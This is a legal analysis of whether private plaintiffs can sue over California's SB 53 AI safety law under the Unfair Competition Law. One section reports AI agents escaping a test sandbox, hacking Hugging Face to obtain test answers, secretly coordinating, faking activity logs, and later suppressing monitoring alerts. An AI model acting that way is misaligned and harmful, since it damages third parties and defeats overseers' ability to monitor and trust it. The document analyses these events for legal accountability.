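OpenAI's wording is a problem for the Midas Project. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it described the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", except for those concerning AI self-improvement. It never promised to publish a tier for each model. A plaintiff who relied only on the missing tiers could easily lose.

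A stronger argument combines the framework with the statute. OpenAI states in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that covered models undergo evaluations before deployment. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize in their transparency reports the assessments they conducted under their frameworks and the results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it had to publish a summary. If it skipped the assessment, it departed from its framework. Without a published summary, OpenAI would have violated the law in either case, so the plaintiff would not need to know whether it did the assessment.

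This argument fails if OpenAI published the information elsewhere. The framework allows for "other reporting" besides system cards, and in early September ConductAtlas recorded a new link on OpenAI's framework page to a "Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra". A plaintiff would have to check that document and everything else released with the model. OpenAI might also argue that its tests for AI self-improvement covered loss of control, at least in part. The missing manipulation assessment matters less because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not list manipulation.

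The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked about the February accusation.

### How a developer can defend itself

OpenAI's framework shows how much careful drafting can protect a developer from claims that it violated its own framework. The company writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, so it could consult none and still comply. It promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it does not specify those levels. Its decision on whether a model has reached a capability threshold reflects "a holistic judgment", which an outsider would struggle to prove wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that California still has to make.

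Promises with a deadline are better targets for a lawsuit because a court could easily decide whether the developer had kept them. OpenAI, for example, commits to assessing its framework at least once every 12 months, deciding every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and publishing justifications for material changes within 30 days. These promises are procedural, however, and breaking one might harm nobody.

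A developer can also weaken its framework. It must publish a justification within 30 days, but the justification doesn't have to be good, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly require the developer to publish it before acting on the new version. A company could relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish its justification three weeks later.

KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all already weakened or abandoned voluntary promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines.

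An amendment to a developer's framework does not excuse an earlier breach. The developer also cannot simply empty the framework, because it must still address all ten required subjects. A developer that merely "clarifies" the old text in a statement, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, may have made a material change without following the procedure for one.

SB 53 lets a developer put its transparency report inside a larger document, such as a system card. The developer is "deemed in compliance" only if the required information is there, so the provision does not excuse an omission.

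Redactions could delay the discovery of a breach. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, but only as far as the reasons for secrecy permit. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, a year longer than the UCL's usual deadline for suing, so the original should still exist when a timely suit begins.

Incident reports are exempt from the public records law, but the exemption does not mention discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents from the other. A plaintiff could therefore ask for the developer's copy of a report. Reaching discovery is the hard part, because the complaint must first survive a motion to dismiss, using facts the plaintiff could find without the developer's help.

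Whistleblowers are unlikely to give private plaintiffs the information they lack. SB 53 protects employees who report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not those who give the same information to a private plaintiff's lawyer. Other laws might protect those employees.

### Was the Hugging Face attack a critical safety incident?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. KQED reported that OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's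 systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Most of the definition of a reportable incident supports him. An incident involving model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither.

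The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. An autonomous cyberattack is the right type of conduct, but Xinhua reports that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, which is far short of $1 billion in damage. A plaintiff could argue that the risk materialized when the attack began and that only luck kept the damage small. That reading is strained because the Legislature deliberately narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

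The state's position looks less secure on the remaining category, deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The law excludes evaluations only if they are "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED described the law differently, writing that it covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

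There was also evidence of deception. An independent investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. METR and Redwood Research published their report in late August, after Snow testified on August 10, so he may not have known these details.

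The plaintiff would still have to show that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The fact that hundreds of agents coordinated in secret and attacked an outside company is decent evidence of that. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to get test answers and came nowhere near causing mass casualties. An official's remark at a hearing would not bind the court, though a judge might give some weight to the agency's view. The attack is a closer case than state officials suggested, but suing over it would be risky.

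A later disclosure may fit the category better. In October OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI confidentially reported the matter to the state. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports about incidents, but the information in them must be anonymized and aggregated, and may not identify any developer.

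A plaintiff might do better to treat the Hugging Face attack as a breach of OpenAI's framework. In that framework, OpenAI says that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (models have limited outgoing network access) and that it continuously monitors its environments. The escape alone proves little, because OpenAI could have sandboxed the model as described and missed an unknown flaw. Evidence that the company saw warnings and carried on would be more damaging. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but outside investigators agreed to examine only the period from June 26 to July 13 and not to assess the company's safeguards.

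OpenAI has since said that California should amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). A broader definition of a reportable incident would help future plaintiffs, but courts presume that new duties do not apply to past conduct.

### Could SB 53 stop being available?

A plaintiff can borrow SB 53 only while its duties are valid. SB 53 itself lets federal rules displace its duties in some ways. For example, a developer can choose to report incidents under a designated federal standard. This would change only the incident-reporting duty, and a plaintiff could still borrow a breach of the federal standard, but that standard would not have to require any report to California.

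Federal rules may not be ready for this role. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the government had still not decided which cyber incidents companies must report under a 2022 law on critical infrastructure.

Under Section 5, SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. If a defense contract prohibits a company from revealing certain test results, the company need not publish them. The company must still follow SB 53 wherever it can obey both the statute and the contract, so having a federal customer is not by itself a defense.

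#### Congress

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts (overrides) it. Congress has considered preempting state AI laws several times. In July 2025 it rejected a ten-year ban on their enforcement, which the California Attorney General's office had strongly opposed.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, revived the idea with a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the bill targets laws related to AI development, which would very likely include SB 53. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A Senate draft reported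 in September would also override state AI laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Bills still pending when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, although sponsors can reintroduce them.

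If Congress preempted SB 53, a plaintiff could not use the UCL to enforce the duties Congress had overridden, even though the UCL, as a general law, might itself survive a federal statute aimed at AI regulation. The effect on earlier violations would depend on the federal wording. If the statute banned "enforcing" state laws, for instance, the parties would dispute whether a private suit counts as enforcement.

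If Congress enacted a duty of care for AI developers, plaintiffs might also be able to borrow it, as the bank customers in *Rose* borrowed the Truth in Savings Act, unless Congress preempted state claims based on that duty.

#### The executive branch

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has "actively opposed" state regulation of frontier AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so to displace SB 53 the administration would need a court ruling, an act of Congress, or a valid regulation issued under one.

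A court order that stopped the Attorney General from enforcing SB 53 would not automatically bind private plaintiffs, because they would not have been parties to that case. But they would still have to overcome the legal argument that persuaded the court.

#### The First Amendment

A developer sued under the UCL could also argue that SB 53 unconstitutionally compels it to speak. Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, support that argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about a law that made online businesses assess and report whether their services might expose children to harmful material. A developer could say that SB 53 likewise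 forces it to give opinions on a contested subject, since experts disagree sharply about how dangerous frontier models are.

California has a decent reply to a First Amendment challenge under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the US Supreme Court gave states more room to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their own services. A model's release date and supported languages are clearly factual. The results of tests for hacking or weapons capabilities look more like product safety data than a company's views on hate speech. A summary of how the developer judges catastrophic risk is more vulnerable because it requires judgment as well as data.

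The other duties are easier to defend under the First Amendment. A duty to follow a framework mainly regulates conduct, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. But an executive's remarks in a public debate about AI risk might receive more protection than a statement in a sales document.

If a court struck down one part of SB 53, the act's severability clause would preserve whatever could operate without that part. For example, the duty to report incidents to the state could survive even if the duty to publish transparency reports did not. Losing the duty to publish a framework would hinder private suits more. Developers might still have to follow their frameworks, but a plaintiff would have no public text to compare with a developer's conduct unless the developer chose to publish one.

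## Does SB 53 bar private claims under the Unfair Competition Law?

SB 53 probably does not bar private UCL claims. It reserves its civil penalties for the Attorney General, but it does not expressly forbid private plaintiffs from basing a UCL claim on a violation. A developer would have to persuade a court that the Legislature excluded such claims by implication. No court appears to have ruled on the question as of early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect.

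### What the word "only" restricts

SB 53's penalty clause, Business and Professions Code section 22757.15(b), limits only who may sue to recover "a civil penalty described in this section". Private UCL plaintiffs can't seek civil penalties. A user might sue to get a subscription fee back, or a competitor might sue for an injunction, and the clause mentions neither remedy.

A developer would call this reading too literal. The penalty is the only sanction in SB 53's safety chapter, so limiting who may recover it looks like limiting who may enforce the chapter. The developer would add that Lucky Stores lost its tobacco case partly because the statute in that case lacked the word "only", which SB 53 contains. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) reads the clause broadly, summarizing it as allowing "enforcement actions by the attorney general only".

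In the statute, "only" limits who may collect a penalty, but that summary applies it to all enforcement of the law. An ordinance that lets only the city collect parking fines would not stop the owner of a blocked driveway from going to court to have the car moved.

The broad reading would also prevent anyone, even the Attorney General, from getting a court order making a developer follow its framework. The safety chapter provides for penalties but not for injunctions, so if the penalty were the only legal consequence of a violation, a company could pay up to $1 million per violation and keep violating its framework. The developer could respond that the clause excludes only private plaintiffs and leaves the Attorney General's powers under the UCL alone. But the clause is about penalties and doesn't distinguish between public and private UCL suits.

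### The savings clause

Section 5(c) of SB 53, in AGORA's copy of the enacted text, makes the act's duties "cumulative with" duties under other laws and provides that they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A plaintiff would argue that the UCL already let people who had lost money sue over unlawful business practices when SB 53 passed, and that SB 53 left that right as it was.

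The developer would first point to the word "existing" in section 5(c). In 2025 nobody had a right to sue a developer for ignoring its safety framework, because no California statute required the developer to follow it. On this view, section 5(c) preserves claims that people could already bring, such as a negligence suit by the victim of an AI-assisted attack, but not claims based on SB 53's new duties.

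This answer is weak because the UCL covers any business conduct that is unlawful when it occurs, so it automatically covers breaches of new duties. Since the UCL already supplies the claim, the plaintiff needs section 5(c) only to confirm that SB 53 didn't take it away.

The developer has a better argument from grammar. The subject of section 5(c) is "the duties and obligations imposed by this act", and the penalty clause imposes no duty on developers. Read strictly, section 5(c) means that the duties don't limit other remedies, which leaves open whether the penalty clause limits them. Section 5(c) would still have a purpose under this reading, because it would stop a developer from arguing that compliance with SB 53 shields it from other lawsuits.

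A court could accept that argument, but two neighboring provisions count against it. Section 5(b) directs courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". According to the Legislature's findings, those purposes include transparency that can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". Liberal construction can help a court choose between two plausible readings of a savings clause, though it can't supply a missing remedy.

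Section 5(f) is more telling because it expressly overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. So when legislators wanted SB 53 to displace other law, they said so in the same section as the savings clause.

#### Does it matter that section 5 is not in the code?

Section 5 is uncodified. It is in the bill the Governor signed but not in the Business and Professions Code, so a lawyer who reads only the code sections will miss it.

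Section 5(c) of SB 53 is law even though it is uncodified. In *Carter v. California Department of Veterans Affairs* (2006), the California Supreme Court treated an uncodified section as part of the statutory law. The court explained in *People v. Canty* (2004) that statements of purpose in uncodified sections can help courts interpret a statute but cannot create or enlarge rights. That limit applies to the findings in section 1 of SB 53 but not to section 5(c), which is an operative rule about the act's effect on other laws.

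SB 53's savings clause is probably outside the code because it covers the whole act, including whistleblower protections in the Labor Code, and so no longer fit in the safety chapter. A developer might argue that legislators moved the clause to weaken it, since SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put the same clause in the code as section 22608. But they also moved the clause on federal preemption from the code to section 5, which could not have made federal law less supreme.

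### The UCL's own rule on other remedies

Section 17205 of the UCL makes the UCL's remedies cumulative to those under all other state laws, "unless otherwise expressly provided". A plaintiff can rely on this provision as well as section 5(c), which concerns SB 53's effect on other laws. Section 17205 concerns the effect of other laws on the UCL, and it does not depend on the grammar of SB 53's savings clause.

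Under section 17205, SB 53 excludes UCL remedies only if it does so expressly, so it isn't enough for a developer to argue that the penalty clause implies an exclusion. The clause doesn't mention the UCL, private lawsuits, injunctions or restitution.

Section 17205 strongly favors the plaintiff but does not settle the matter. In *Zhang*, five justices of the California Supreme Court excluded an insurance statute as a basis for UCL claims even though it contained no express bar. A developer that loses on the wording of SB 53 can therefore still argue for an implied bar.

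### How the Legislature writes an express bar

California legislators have several ways of keeping private plaintiffs out, and SB 53 uses none of them:

| Law | Operative words | What they restrict |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act, Civil Code section 1798.150(c) | Nothing in the law is to serve as "the basis for a private right of action under any other law" | Private claims under other laws |
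| Age-Appropriate Design Code, Civil Code section 1798.99.35(d) | Courts may not read the law as supporting a "private right of action under this title or any other law" | Private claims under this law or others |
| Civil Code section 1748.83(a) | Any "action for a violation" of the chapter "may be brought only by" listed public lawyers | Any action for a violation |
| SB 53, section 22757.15(b) | "A civil penalty described in this section shall be recovered" in an action "brought only by the Attorney General" | Recovery of the penalty |

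The Consumer Privacy Act lets consumers sue over certain data breaches. It bars them from using its other rules as the basis for claims under "any other law," which plainly includes the UCL.

The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act (2022), the children's privacy law at issue in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, is the most useful comparison because it both limits who can recover penalties and expressly bars private claims. Subdivision (a) provides that penalties be "recovered only in a civil action" by the Attorney General, much like SB 53's penalty clause. Subdivision (d) separately rules out private claims based on the Act under any law. If subdivision (a) already barred those claims, subdivision (d) would add nothing, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless.

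A developer could reply that drafters often repeat themselves to be safe, or that the drafters of the children's law may have copied subdivision (d) from the Consumer Privacy Act only because their law supplements it. Both explanations are plausible, but the sentence already existed when legislators wrote SB 53, and they could easily have added it.

Civil Code section 1748.83 restricts who may bring "an action for a violation," which is much broader than restricting who may recover a penalty. A plaintiff might argue that a UCL suit is an action for unfair competition, not for a violation of that chapter. But after *Zhang*, a court could easily find that the Legislature meant to exclude private enforcement.

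Section 1748.83 also has a savings clause, which matches the first part of SB 53's almost word for word. Both clauses make their chapter's duties cumulative and preserve duties under other laws, but only SB 53's also protects "rights or remedies under existing law". SB 53, which restricts only penalties, therefore expressly preserves other remedies, while the statute that restricts every action does not. The contrast may be accidental, but it favors the plaintiff.

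### How the enforcement language changed

The legislative history helps developers on one point, since the word "only" was new in SB 53. The official digest of an April 2024 version of *SB 1047* (2024) said the bill provided for a civil penalty "to be recovered by the Attorney General", but did not describe that power as exclusive.

By August 2024, the enforcement section had grown. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final version of SB 1047, would have let the Attorney General sue over violations of its safety chapter and seek injunctions, damages, punitive damages and attorney's fees. For the most serious violations, he could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. The section ended with a provision that it did not "limit the application of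 other laws".

SB 53 began with much less. Its text of July 8, 2025 left the size of the penalty blank and provided that the penalty "shall be assessed in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on July 16, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection filled in the amounts:

- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, with 30 days to fix a first violation;
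- up to $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous, but not both;
- up to $1 million for a first violation that was both knowing and dangerous, and up to $10 million for later ones.

In September, legislators replaced these tiers with the current cap of $1 million. In the sentence about the Attorney General, they also changed "the civil penalty" to "a civil penalty described in this section" and "assessed" to "recovered". The new wording ties the restriction more closely to the penalty in that section, but the change looks like routine editing, so it is weak support for a plaintiff's argument.

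The savings clause has the same wording in the July text and the enacted version, so it survived the amendments that weakened much of the rest of the bill. The July text contained no private right to sue over the safety duties, so legislators did not remove one between July and September. A developer therefore can't point to a deleted clause as proof that legislators considered private enforcement and rejected it.

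#### What the committee analyses leave out

The Assembly privacy committee's September analysis describes the loss of independent audits and tiered penalties, and calls the result "a much more lenient enforcement mechanism and penalty" than SB 1047's. It doesn't mention the UCL, or any private suits except those by whistleblowers. The enforcement passages of the July analysis don't either.

The floor analyses, which staff write for legislators before a vote, give the developer a little support. The summary in the Assembly's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), refers to "enforcement by the Attorney General". The final Senate floor analysis lists potential costs to the courts from "enforcement actions and whistleblower cases", with no separate entry for consumer suits. It also reports that the Justice Department expected to need eight new staff, at about $2 million a year.

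A developer would argue that legislators voted for the bill believing that only the state and whistleblowers would sue. Many of them may well have assumed this, if they considered the question. But a budget estimate is weak evidence of what a statute means, and the phrase "enforcement actions" is vague enough to cover almost anything.

The bill's opponents didn't raise private suits either, at least in the objections the committee printed. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", but they did not ask for a sentence barring private claims. Their silence is weak evidence, because they may have thought the bill already excluded such claims or may have overlooked the UCL.

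### The case for an implied bar

A developer's best chance is to persuade a court that SB 53's enforcement provisions make sense only if private plaintiffs cannot sue over violations. It can make at least four arguments for that reading, and they are more persuasive together than separately.

#### Penalties that depend on severity

SB 53 ties the size of the penalty to the severity of the violation, so someone has to judge how severe each violation is. A late transparency report might deserve a small fine or none, while hiding a dangerous test result might deserve the maximum. The developer would argue that legislators gave this judgment to one public official because they didn't want hundreds of private lawyers suing over every missed deadline.

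But private UCL suits don't produce penalties, so they can't disrupt SB 53's penalty scale. A judge can also consider severity when deciding whether to issue an injunction and what it should require. And the Age-Appropriate Design Code scales its penalties too, up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Legislators still added an express bar to that law, so they evidently didn't rely on scaled penalties to keep private plaintiffs out.

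#### Confidential reports

A private lawsuit could give a plaintiff's lawyer information that SB 53 restricts even within government. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to developers' reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Before officials pass incident reports to other parts of government, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. In section 6 of the act, the Legislature found that releasing such material could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

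This is the best of the four arguments, because a report explaining how a model evaded its safeguards might help somebody reproduce the evasion. However, courts routinely handle dangerous and valuable secrets, using protective orders, sealed filings and limits on who may see a document. Many claims, such as a claim that a developer published no transparency report, wouldn't need the confidential reports.

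The children's privacy law makes companies' risk assessments confidential, yet legislators still wrote a separate bar on private claims. This suggests that confidentiality alone doesn't bar such claims. A court worried about secrecy under SB 53 could restrict access to the sensitive documents without barring every claim.

#### A right to sue for whistleblowers alone

SB 53 gives only whistleblowers a right to sue. When legislators give a right to one group, courts often infer that they meant to deny it to others.

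The inference is sound, but it shows only that users and competitors have no right to sue under SB 53 itself. A UCL plaintiff can concede that without giving up the UCL claim. The whistleblower provisions also give employees protections that the UCL does not. For instance, once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Legislators had good reason to write those rules even if they expected other people to use the UCL.

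A sharper version of the argument relies on Labor Code section 1107.1(j)(2), which makes the whistleblower remedies cumulative to those under "all other laws of this state". The penalty clause has no such sentence. The developer would argue that legislators knew how to preserve other remedies and did so only for employees.

Section 5(c) weakens this otherwise strong point because it covers the whole act, including the safety chapter. Section 17205 also already makes UCL remedies cumulative, so the Labor Code sentence probably repeats a rule that would apply without it. That slightly weakens the plaintiff's argument about the children's privacy law, because it shows that California's drafters sometimes restate existing rules.

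#### A compromise that private suits would upset

Legislators softened SB 53 to reduce opposition. They lowered the penalties, narrowed the duties, and reduced the number of people who could sue by removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. A developer would argue that it makes no sense for legislators to make these concessions and then expose the same companies to class actions.

But a compromise consists of what the parties agreed to write down. The opponents got a lower cap, fewer duties and an exception for good faith, and a UCL defendant benefits from most of that too. For example, a statement allowed by SB 53 isn't unlawful under the UCL. The opponents didn't get a bar on private claims, and the savings clause remained. A judge who added a bar to honor the spirit of the deal would give the opponents a concession that the text doesn't contain.

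#### Is there an agency to decide these disputes?

SB 53 has no system comparable to the one in *Loeffler*, which a developer could also cite against private claims. The tax code displaced consumer claims in that case because it had its own system for deciding whether a sale was taxable. Under SB 53, members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which "may" review their reports but doesn't have to. The office doesn't hold hearings, decide whether a developer complied with its framework or order refunds. The July version of the bill would have let the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power. The Department of Technology now only recommends changes to the definitions.

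So a private plaintiff would not be bypassing a complaint procedure that SB 53 created. This leaves *Zhang* as the developer's best precedent, but it is a poor fit because the court there relied on *Moradi-Shalal*, its own earlier decision about the same insurance statute. There is no such earlier decision about SB 53. The bill's committee analyses associate enforcement with the Attorney General, but they don't report any decision to exclude the UCL.

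### What lawyers have said

Law firms mostly agree that SB 53 gives the public no direct right to sue. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* states that the act has a private right of action for whistleblowers but none for its other provisions. Latham & Watkins's *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* similarly contrasts whistleblower suits with penalties that the Attorney General enforces.

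These summaries don't establish that private people can't sue at all, because a statute can lack a private right of action and still support a UCL claim, as the tobacco law did in *Stop Youth Addiction*. Steptoe's statement is correct but doesn't settle whether a UCL claim is available. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) is also precise, since it describes the Attorney General as enforcing the civil penalty rather than the entire act.

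McGuireWoods makes the strongest statement, but it does so in one line of a list of the act's provisions, without argument. None of these firms analyzes section 17205 or the savings clause in its passages on enforcement. There also appears to be no scholarly work on whether plaintiffs can sue over SB 53 violations under the UCL. A developer therefore can't claim that lawyers have settled on its reading, and a plaintiff has no published analysis to cite in reply.

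### How strong is the plaintiff's position?

The plaintiff has the better reading. The penalty clause restricts only penalties, the savings clause preserves other remedies, and section 17205 requires any exclusion to be express, and SB 53 contains none. The developer needs a court to infer a bar from the act's structure, even though legislators had written express bars into similar laws. There is roughly a 75% chance that the California Supreme Court would allow the claim.

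Most of the remaining doubt comes from *Zhang*, which left the test for an implied bar vague. A judge who dislikes private enforcement of AI safety rules could write a credible opinion dismissing the case, based on the phrase "only by the Attorney General", the confidentiality rules and the softened penalties. The judge would have to explain why section 5(c) doesn't prevent dismissal, which is difficult but possible.

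The first rulings may do little to settle whether SB 53 bars these claims. A California trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, and a federal judge who hears a UCL claim can only predict how the California Supreme Court would rule. A published opinion from a California Court of Appeal would generally bind trial courts across the state, but getting one could easily take several years.

The Legislature could settle the question faster by copying the sentence from the children's privacy law into SB 53, or by stating that nothing in the penalty clause limits UCL claims. Lawmakers will have an occasion to revisit the act when the Department of Technology submits its first recommendations on the act's definitions, which are due by January 1, 2027.

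## How have courts treated other laws that make companies publish and follow policies?

No court appears to have decided a UCL claim that borrows one of California's AI disclosure laws, so the closest precedents concern privacy policies, supply chains and hospital prices. Some plaintiffs in these cases accused a company of breaking a disclosure statute, while others conceded that the company had obeyed the statute but argued that it should have disclosed more. Courts have firmly rejected demands for extra disclosure but have left open claims based on an actual violation. A plaintiff suing over SB 53 therefore needs to identify exactly which duty in the statute or the developer's own framework the developer broke.

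### The Online Privacy Protection Act

The law most like SB 53 is California's Online Privacy Protection Act, which is in the same division of the Business and Professions Code. Under *Business and Professions Code Section 22575* (2023), a commercial website or online service that collects personal information about Californians must post a privacy policy. An operator violates this duty only if it fails to post a policy within 30 days after being notified that it hasn't. The act lists subjects the policy must cover but mostly lets the company decide what to promise, as SB 53 does with safety frameworks.

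The act also requires companies to keep those promises. An operator violates California's *Business and Professions Code section 22576* if it fails to follow its posted policy either "knowingly and willfully" or "negligently and materially". Suppose a retailer's policy promises never to sell customers' addresses. If a manager deliberately sells one address, the retailer has violated the act, even if the sale was immaterial. If a careless employee sends the address to a marketing firm by mistake, the plaintiff must also show that the lapse was material.

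SB 53's text is stricter. A large developer must "comply with" its framework, and the statute doesn't excuse careless or minor departures. A developer would probably ask the court to read in a requirement that the breach be material. But California legislators included such a requirement in the privacy act. They also used the word "materially" in SB 53's ban on false statements and added a good-faith exception there, but they put neither limit on the duty to follow the framework. A court that respects the text should treat even a small departure as a violation, though it may decide that one warrants little remedy.

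The privacy act contains no penalties and names no enforcer. In *People ex rel. Harris v. Delta Air Lines* (2016), a California Court of Appeal wrote that the act "does not provide for a private action or public prosecution". The Attorney General had sued Delta under the UCL because its mobile app lacked a posted privacy policy. She lost because federal airline law preempted the claim, and the court did not rule out UCL claims based on the privacy act. If such claims were barred, a company could ignore the act without any direct legal consequence. SB 53 similarly imposes duties on smaller frontier developers but no penalties for breaking them.

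#### The Yahoo litigation

Private plaintiffs tried to use the privacy act after hackers broke into Yahoo's systems several times between 2013 and 2016. Yahoo's privacy policy promised safeguards "that comply with federal regulations". The plaintiffs alleged that the company used an encryption method that experts had long considered broken, and that it waited years to tell users about the attacks.

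Judge Lucy Koh of the Northern District of California, a federal trial court, ruled on their first complaint in *In re Yahoo! Inc. Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2017). The plaintiffs had named four predicate statutes for their unlawful-prong claim:

- the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which bans certain deceptive sales practices;
- the Customer Records Act, which requires businesses to notify Californians promptly of data breaches;
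- the federal Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of private messages;
- the Online Privacy Protection Act.

The plaintiffs also sued directly under each of these statutes. Judge Koh reasoned that if a direct claim was adequate, the UCL claim based on the same statute was adequate too. Only the Customer Records Act claim survived, because two Californians had plausibly alleged that Yahoo's delay stopped them from protecting themselves, such as by changing their passwords. That one valid predicate was enough for the unlawful-prong claim to go ahead.

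Judge Koh dismissed the direct claim under the privacy act with prejudice, so the plaintiffs could not file it again. They did not dispute that the act gives private people no right to sue, or that the two Californians fell outside its definition of "consumers". The plaintiffs argued instead that Yahoo's conduct was "unfair" because it offended the public policy behind the act, and the judge let that argument proceed.

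This dismissal gives an AI developer little support for arguing that a plaintiff can't borrow a statute that has no private right of action, because Judge Koh was ruling on the direct claim. She treated a valid direct claim as sufficient for an unlawful-prong claim but did not hold that one was necessary. Such a holding would have contradicted *Stop Youth Addiction*, in which the plaintiff had no right to sue under the tobacco law. The plaintiffs before Judge Koh had also conceded that they had not pleaded a violation of the privacy act, so they had no violation to borrow.

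An SB 53 plaintiff would be safer pleading the statute only as the predicate for a UCL claim. A separate claim "for violation of SB 53" would probably fail, and it would let the developer argue that the UCL claim should fail too. The Yahoo plaintiffs dropped their direct privacy-act claim when they rewrote their complaint. Yahoo then attacked the unlawful-prong claim only by arguing that three plaintiffs lacked standing, according to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2018). So Judge Koh never decided whether a private plaintiff can base an unlawful-prong claim on the privacy act.

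A complaint must also explain how the defendant violated the statutes it lists. In *Schmitt et al v. SN Servicing Corporation* (2021), another data-breach case in the same court, the plaintiffs' unlawful-prong claim failed because they alleged that a loan servicer had violated five statutes but gave no specifics. An SB 53 complaint should quote the commitment in the framework and allege what the developer did instead.

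In its 2017 ruling, the Northern District of California also considered how to read a company's policy. Yahoo had promised that only employees who needed users' personal information would have access to it. The company argued that its terms of service made clear that no system could be "100% secure". Judge Koh held that these disclaimers did not cancel the promise, which at least required Yahoo to make reasonable efforts to keep outsiders away from the data.

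That was a breach-of-contract claim, but the reasoning could also apply to safety frameworks. If a developer commits to monitoring its models during testing, a general warning that monitoring is imperfect shouldn't excuse it for switching the monitoring off. The ruling is less useful against a framework stating that the company "may" consult outside experts, because that wording doesn't commit the company to anything.

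### The Supply Chains Act

The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 (Civil Code section 1714.43) also makes companies publish information about how they manage a serious risk. It applies to retailers and manufacturers that do business in California and have more than $100 million in annual worldwide gross receipts. They must disclose on their websites what they do to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their direct supply chains. The disclosures cover supply chain verification, supplier audits, supplier certification, internal accountability and staff training.

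The act doesn't require a company to do any of these things. A company that never audits its suppliers can comply by disclosing that it doesn't. SB 53 also leaves much of a framework's content to the developer, but a large developer must follow the framework it publishes.

The two laws also differ on remedies. The only remedy for violating the Supply Chains Act is a suit by the Attorney General for an injunction, according to the legal blog post *Court Applies Safe Harbor Doctrine To CA Transparency in Supply Chains Act* (2016). The subdivision that sets this limit also preserves remedies for violations of other laws, so a shopper can still sue over a false advertisement. But a private UCL claim based only on a missing supply-chain disclosure would almost certainly fail, because under section 17205, UCL remedies are unavailable when another statute expressly makes its own remedy exclusive.

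| Law | Duty to publish | Duty to follow what the company publishes | Exclusive remedy | Savings clause |
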